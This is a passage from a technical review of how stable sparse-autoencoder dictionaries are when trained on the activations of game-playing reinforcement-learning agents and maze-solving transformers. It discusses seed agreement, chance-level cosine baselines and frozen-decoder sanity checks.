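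The closest study, *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*, uses a transformer with 5 million parameters that plays Craftax, a relative of the two-dimensional, Minecraft-style survival game Crafter. The researchers trained probes to find where the agent represented intermediate goals and tried to retarget it by editing those representations, with little success. Changing the weights worked better. By fine-tuning only a few parameters, they located small groups that determine which rewards the agent maximises. They conclude that the agent has goal-dependent reflexes that can be at least partly redirected, but no long-range planning that can be redirected. The Heist result could have the same interpretation. An offset that sends the agent to the green key may switch it from one learned habit to another, without the network having a general representation of its current goal that could be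 set to an arbitrary object.

A study of robot control offers a better way to choose and clamp latents than the Heist test. *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing* (2026) trains an autoencoder with an L1 penalty on the activations of a frozen policy that controls several robots. A separate steering policy then learns to edit a few latents, and the rest pass through unchanged. To choose them, the study scores latent $j$ by

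$$S_j = \operatorname{mean}_s |\rho_{j,s}| - \operatorname{std}_s |\rho_{j,s}| ,$$

where $\rho_{j,s}$ is the correlation between the latent and the behaviour of interest on one part $s$ of the recorded trajectories. A latent with correlations of 0.6 on all three of three parts scores 0.6. One with correlations of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 has a higher mean but scores only about 0.26, because its relationship with the behaviour is unreliable.

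The Heist researchers picked latents by how often extreme clamps succeeded. Picking latents by their correlation with the agent's next target in ordinary play, and then clamping them, would base the choice on normal activation values, but it would still miss latents that encode the target by their strength. For example, if a latent has strength 1 when the next target is the blue key, 2 for the green and 3 for the red, and the three are equally common, its correlation with "the next target is green" is exactly zero, even though a value of 2 always means green.

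## Checking whether the dictionary is stable

The Heist researchers trained five autoencoders on each layer and drew one conclusion from all of them, but the five dictionaries for a layer may have contained different latents. If a "green key" latent appears in one training run and not in the next, it reflects that run more than the agent.

### Four comparisons

A dictionary can change when any of four things changes, and agreement means something different in each case.

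| What changes | What agreement would show | How to match latents |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed of the autoencoder | The activations determine the latents, not the starting weights | Direction or activity |
| Number of latents | The concepts don't depend on the width someone chose | Direction, allowing several latents in the larger dictionary for one in the smaller |
| Checkpoint of the same agent | The agent's representation has settled | Activity, or direction if the checkpoints are close together |
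| Agent, trained the same way from another random start | The feature comes from the game and the training method, not from one network | Activity |

Matching by direction compares decoder columns. If both columns have length 1, their cosine similarity is $\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{d}'_j$, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Each latent can be matched to the most similar column in the other dictionary, or the Hungarian algorithm can find the one-to-one pairing with the largest total similarity.

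Directions from two dictionaries are comparable only if the dictionaries share a coordinate system, as they do when both autoencoders are trained on the same layer of the same agent. Separately trained agents don't share one, because channel 5 of one agent doesn't correspond to channel 5 of the other, so their directions would look unrelated even if both agents represented keys in the same way. Checkpoints of one agent partly share a coordinate system, since training changes the weights gradually.

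Matching by activity avoids this problem. We run both networks on the same screens, record the set of squares $A$ where one latent is active and the set $B$ where the other is, and compute the overlap

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

Two unrelated latents that are each active on 16% of squares would have an overlap of about 0.09. Game frames are repetitive, so comparing one latent's record with the other's from a different episode gives a more realistic chance level. The screens should also come from levels that neither autoencoder trained on, because a dictionary could memorise mazes. *Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026), a study of driving models, holds out whole driving logs when testing latents and penalises an autoencoder if a classifier can identify from its latents which log a frame came from.

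Matching latents by when they are active can pair latents that represent different things, an error that matching by direction avoids. If the coin is always beside the wall, a coin latent and a latent that blends coin and wall are active on the same squares and count as a match.

### What chance produces in 32 dimensions

In work on language models, two latents usually count as the same if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7. That rule comes from layers with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, where random directions are almost perpendicular, unlike in a narrow layer.

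The cosine between a fixed direction and a random one averages zero, with a spread of $1/\sqrt{d}$. This is 0.18 in 32 dimensions and 0.044 in 512. The largest of 2,048 draws from a normal distribution typically lies about 3.4 spreads above zero, which would put the best match at 0.60 and 0.15. The normal approximation is slightly too generous in low dimensions, because a cosine cannot exceed 1. The exact probability that one random direction has a cosine above $t$ is

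$$P_d(t) = \frac{\Gamma(d/2)}{\sqrt{\pi}\,\Gamma\big((d-1)/2\big)} \int_t^1 (1-u^2)^{(d-3)/2}\, du ,$$

and the best of $n$ random directions stays below $t$ with probability $(1 - P_d(t))^n$. Setting this to one half gives the typical best match.

| Dimensions | Typical best match among 128 directions | Among 2,048 directions | Share with a match above 0.7 among 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 83% |
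| 32 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.6% |
| 128 | 0.22 | 0.30 | Practically none |
| 512 | 0.11 | 0.15 | Practically none |

The 0.7 rule holds in the second row only if the directions are spread evenly over all 32 dimensions. Activations are rarely spread that evenly, and decoder columns tend to point where the activations vary most. If the columns therefore use only about 16 dimensions, two unrelated dictionaries of 2,048 latents would appear to share most of their features.

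Average cosines are easier to misread than thresholds. An average cosine of 0.5 is strong agreement in a 512-dimensional layer but slightly below chance for 2,048 latents on 32 channels. Dictionary size also affects the comparison. In 32 dimensions, going from 128 to 2,048 latents raises the typical best match from 0.44 to 0.56 without any learning, so concepts may seem to persist better in a wider dictionary when they don't.

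The remedy is to match the trained dictionary against a random one of the same size. The random directions should follow the shape of the activations. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give a simple recipe, which they use to initialise autoencoders: estimate the covariance of the activations, draw vectors from a normal distribution with that covariance, and scale them to length 1. The 99th percentile of the resulting best matches would make a better threshold than 0.7. For averages, the score

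$$\frac{s - s_{\text{random}}}{1 - s_{\text{random}}}$$

puts layers of different widths on one scale. With 2,048 latents, a similarity of $s = 0.7$ becomes 0.32 in 32 dimensions and 0.65 in 512.

Perfect agreement between seeds can also be a bad sign in a narrow layer, because an autoencoder that copies the layer's channels learns the same dictionary with every seed.

### Different seeds, different latents

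The best-known evidence on seeds comes from language models. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order but different starting weights. They paired the latents by encoder row and again by decoder column, and called a latent shared if it had the same partner in both pairings with a cosine of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the 32,768 latents were shared, and only 30% of 131,000 on the larger model Llama 3 8B. Across nine seeds, about 35% of an autoencoder's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

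Some of the latents without a counterpart were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. Its written description predicted its activity with a score of 0.87, but its closest match in the other dictionary had a similarity of 0.10. A single run therefore misses features that another run would find. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up the activations rather than a list of the features the model uses.

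In their ablations, agreement fell with more latents or a larger $K$, rose with longer training, and was higher for autoencoders with an L1 penalty than for TopK autoencoders. We would therefore expect the Heist dictionaries (128 latents, L1) to be more stable than the Sokoban ones (512 or more, TopK), though the extra stability could come from copying.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured stability one latent at a time. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of the language model GPT-2 and estimated how often each latent reappears,

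$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{\text{number of other autoencoders with a column at cosine} \ge 0.7}{95}.$$

| Autoencoder | L0 | Explained variance | Latents in at least 95% of runs | Latents in at most 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 10% |

The L1 autoencoders were more stable than the TopK ones but reconstructed less accurately. Even with 10 billion tokens of training data, about 8% of the TopK latents still appeared in almost no other run. These unstable latents matter less to the model, since removing them damaged reconstruction and next-word prediction far less than removing a quarter as many stable ones.

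The unstable latents of different runs occupy roughly the same region of the activation space, but each run divides the region differently. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in 32 dimensions with eight active features, which happen to be the Sokoban layer's width and its published $K$. Of 100 true features, 80 pointed in generic directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost every time, but latents for the other 20 reappeared only about 25% of the time. A single latent placed at a random angle in the plane would match as often, because a cosine of 0.7 allows 46 degrees on either side, which together cover about a quarter of the circle.

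Game agents probably have planes like this. The direction to a goal has a left–right part and an up–down part, and a network could represent every heading as a point in the plane they span. One autoencoder might divide that plane into "up" and "right", and another might divide it equally well into diagonals. Comparing whole subspaces would then be fairer than comparing latents, but it also needs a baseline, because two random $r$-dimensional subspaces of a $d$-dimensional space share on average a fraction $r/d$ of their variance. For 20 dimensions out of 32, that is 62%.

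The amount of training data affects individual latents more than it affects reconstruction. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on 5 to 50 million tokens and compared them with reference autoencoders trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was close to the reference even at the smallest token counts. On the language model Gemma-2-2B, the share of latents that matched the reference on the same strict test rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million for a BatchTopK autoencoder, and from 28% to 47% for one with an L1 penalty.

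Even these figures may overstate how stable the dictionary is. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the matched latents have the same index number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless both autoencoders started from the same weights. Paulo and Belrose warn of the same problem in a widely used public collection of autoencoders for the Gemma models. Every autoencoder in it started from one seed, so studies that match latents within the collection may find matches partly because of the shared initialisation.

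Game data probably make dictionaries less stable, because they are more repetitive than text. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that more data leads two autoencoders to the same latents only if, among other conditions, a single best dictionary exists. That condition fails when the policy represents headings as directions in a plane, or when two objects always appear together in the generated levels.

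### Tying the dictionary to the data

Vision researchers have proposed a direct remedy. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, define the stability of two dictionaries with $n$ unit-length directions as the average cosine after the best one-to-one pairing,

$$\text{Stability}(D, D') = \max_{\Pi} \frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(D^{\top} \Pi D'\big),$$

where $\Pi$ reorders the directions. TopK autoencoders on the image model DINOv2 scored about 0.5 across four seeds. Fel and colleagues take this to mean, as a first approximation, that half the concepts recur and half are new. The average alone cannot show that, because every latent matching at 0.5 would give the same score.

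Their formula also lets $\Pi$ flip signs, so a direction counts as a match for its opposite. The Sokoban agent stores solved and unsolved targets as opposite signs of one channel, so the formula would wrongly treat "solved" as a perfect match for "unsolved".

An archetypal autoencoder computes its dictionary as

$$D = WA, \qquad W \ge 0, \quad \text{each row of } W \text{ sums to } 1,$$

where the rows of $A$ are real activation vectors and the rows of $D$ are the dictionary directions. Every direction is then a weighted average of activations that the network actually produced, and a random start can't leave a latent in an empty part of the space. A relaxed version allows small departures from these averages. Fel and colleagues report that it reconstructs activations as well as standard autoencoders do and is about as stable as older methods of dictionary learning.

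For a game agent, the constraint can make the dictionary stable but wrong. In the earlier CoinRun example, where the coin $(1,0)$ never appears without the wall $(0,1)$, the activations are $(0,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$. No weighted average of these lies in the direction $(1,0)$. The closest available direction is the blend of coin and wall, $(1,1)$, which is 45 degrees away. An archetypal autoencoder would learn this blend from every seed, so it needs varied levels even more than an ordinary autoencoder does.

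### Random dictionaries and untrained networks

If a dictionary is stable, something other than the seed determines its latents, but they may still not be the network's features. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether autoencoders recover known features, using artificial activations of 100 dimensions built from 3,200 features, of which about 20 were active at a time. The autoencoders had the right number of latents and the right L0. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while three other designs recovered almost none despite explaining about 67% of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, all four designs explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the rest 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. An autoencoder trained on a game policy may therefore miss the objects of interest, which are rare, and recover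 common features such as walls.

They then trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B with parts held at random values. One had its decoder frozen at random directions. In another, the "soft-frozen" version, each decoder column could move only while its cosine similarity with its random starting direction stayed at 0.8 or more.

| At an L0 of 160 | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
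| Explained variance (JumpReLU autoencoder) | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Automatic interpretability score (BatchTopK autoencoder) | 0.90 | 0.88 | – |

The soft-frozen version also came close on concept detection (0.69 against 0.72) and editing facts (0.73 against 0.72). Korznikov and colleagues conclude that such scores can't establish that an autoencoder has learned real features. This baseline is only loosely random, though, because a cosine of 0.8 lets a column turn by up to 37 degrees. By the chance calculation above, the nearest of its 73,728 random columns lies about 85 degrees from any given feature, so it could get within 48 degrees, a cosine of 0.67. In a 32-dimensional layer with 2,048 latents, the nearest column starts 56 degrees away and could get within 19 degrees, a cosine of 0.95. The soft-frozen test would be almost useless there, because a soft-frozen dictionary could learn nearly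 everything a free one could.

A fully frozen decoder would be a more informative test for small agents, and a trained decoder might not do much better. Suppose the activations vary equally in all 32 dimensions, and we repeatedly pick the random direction closest to the activation and subtract the part it explains. Each step removes about $0.56^2 \approx 31\%$ of what is left, so after eight steps about $0.69^8 \approx 5\%$ remains. By this estimate, 2,048 random directions with $K = 8$ could explain 95% of the variance of pure noise, compared with 72% for copying the eight largest channels. Taufeeque and colleagues kept Sokoban autoencoders that explained more than 90% of the variance.

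A real encoder would do worse because it chooses all eight latents in one pass. The same estimate gives 72% for the frozen decoder on Gemma, where the measured figure was 58%. Even so, we can learn very little from high explained variance in a 32-channel layer with thousands of latents until someone trains a version with a frozen decoder for comparison.

Another baseline replaces the network instead of the dictionary. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, but automatic descriptions of the latents could still score highly. For game agents, the equivalent would be to run an untrained copy of the policy network on screens from the trained agent's play. Random filters still give a key-coloured patch a distinctive activation vector, so an autoencoder might find a clean "key" or "target" latent there. It probably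 wouldn't find a "next move left" latent, since the agent's next move isn't drawn on the screen. Comparing the trained and untrained policies would separate latents that describe the picture from those that reflect what training added.

### Two transformers that write out maze solutions

The published dictionaries closest to those of maze-playing agents come from *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*. Its models learned to continue text and are not reinforcement-learning agents. The text lists the open connections between neighbouring cells, then gives a start, a target and the path between them. The paper analyses two models, Stan and Terry, which solved 96.6% and 94.3% of mazes respectively. Each has six layers, 512 dimensions and about 19 million parameters.

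The researchers trained autoencoders with an expansion factor of 4 (2,048 latents) on the activations after the first layer. To find the latents for each connection, they trained decision trees to predict from the latents whether the connection was present. In Terry, one latent was enough for each connection. Stan used two per connection, one specific to that connection and one general semicolon latent.

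The researchers checked the latents in a way that no study of a game agent has matched. Some attention heads, the parts of a transformer that copy information from earlier positions, gather the names of the two connected cells at each semicolon. The researchers used the heads' weights to work out what each head should write there, then compared it with the decoder columns. In Stan, the agreement was excellent after they subtracted 0.6 times the general semicolon latent, a weight they chose to maximise the agreement. They also replaced the output of individual heads with its average over mazes without a given connection, and the latents for that connection responded. Because the weights and the autoencoder are separate ways of finding the same features, the match is better evidence than training a second autoencoder from a different seed would be. In Terry, the role of each head was harder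 to identify.

A second autoencoder trained on Stan learned the same two-part code. This check across seeds shows only that the same type of representation recurred, which is weaker evidence of stability than a count of matching dictionary columns. Such a count would have been easy to interpret at 512 dimensions, because the typical chance match is only 0.15.

The researchers then edited latents in 200 mazes for each connection. They raised a latent to the largest value they had seen to make the model act as though the connection existed, and set it to zero to make the model act as though the connection were closed. Adding connections worked better than removing them, but the evidence for this difference comes mainly from Terry. Adding connections worked in 35% of Stan's cases. All of Stan's removals failed, but for an unrelated reason. The test needed mazes with more connections than Stan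 had seen in training, and Stan couldn't process them.

The researchers suggest that the models rely more on signs that a connection exists than on signs that it doesn't. Redundancy may also explain it, since the names of the two cells are still in the text and later layers can use them to recover a connection that an edit has removed. The mouse network showed the opposite pattern, in which subtracting the cheese vector worked and adding it did almost nothing. Its later layers receive the image only through the layer under study, so they have no other way to find cheese that an edit has hidden.

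### Which checks the game studies have run

None of the studies of game-playing agents appears to have published a latent-by-latent match of two dictionaries. All of them except the Game of Hidden Rules study have done something close to at least one of the four checks.

| Study | Autoencoder seeds | Dictionary sizes | Checkpoints | Agents trained alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heist | Five autoencoders per layer, no matching reported | One size | 60 saved, most results from one | One agent |
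| Sokoban | None reported | Three sizes, used to choose settings | None reported | Automatic labels for channels in four more networks |
| Ms. Pac-Man | One autoencoder per network | One size | None reported | Live-latent counts for 24 networks |
| Game of Hidden Rules | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |

Neither of the two entries on agents trained the same way tests whether a dictionary is stable. The Sokoban labels are for channels, not latents, and the Ms. Pac-Man counts could be identical for two networks that share no latents.

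The five Heist autoencoders come closest to a finished seed check, because matching their decoder columns would require no new training. But five runs are too few to measure how reliably an individual latent reappears. A latent that reappears in 75% of runs would appear in all four other runs 32% of the time, and would then be indistinguishable from one that always reappears.
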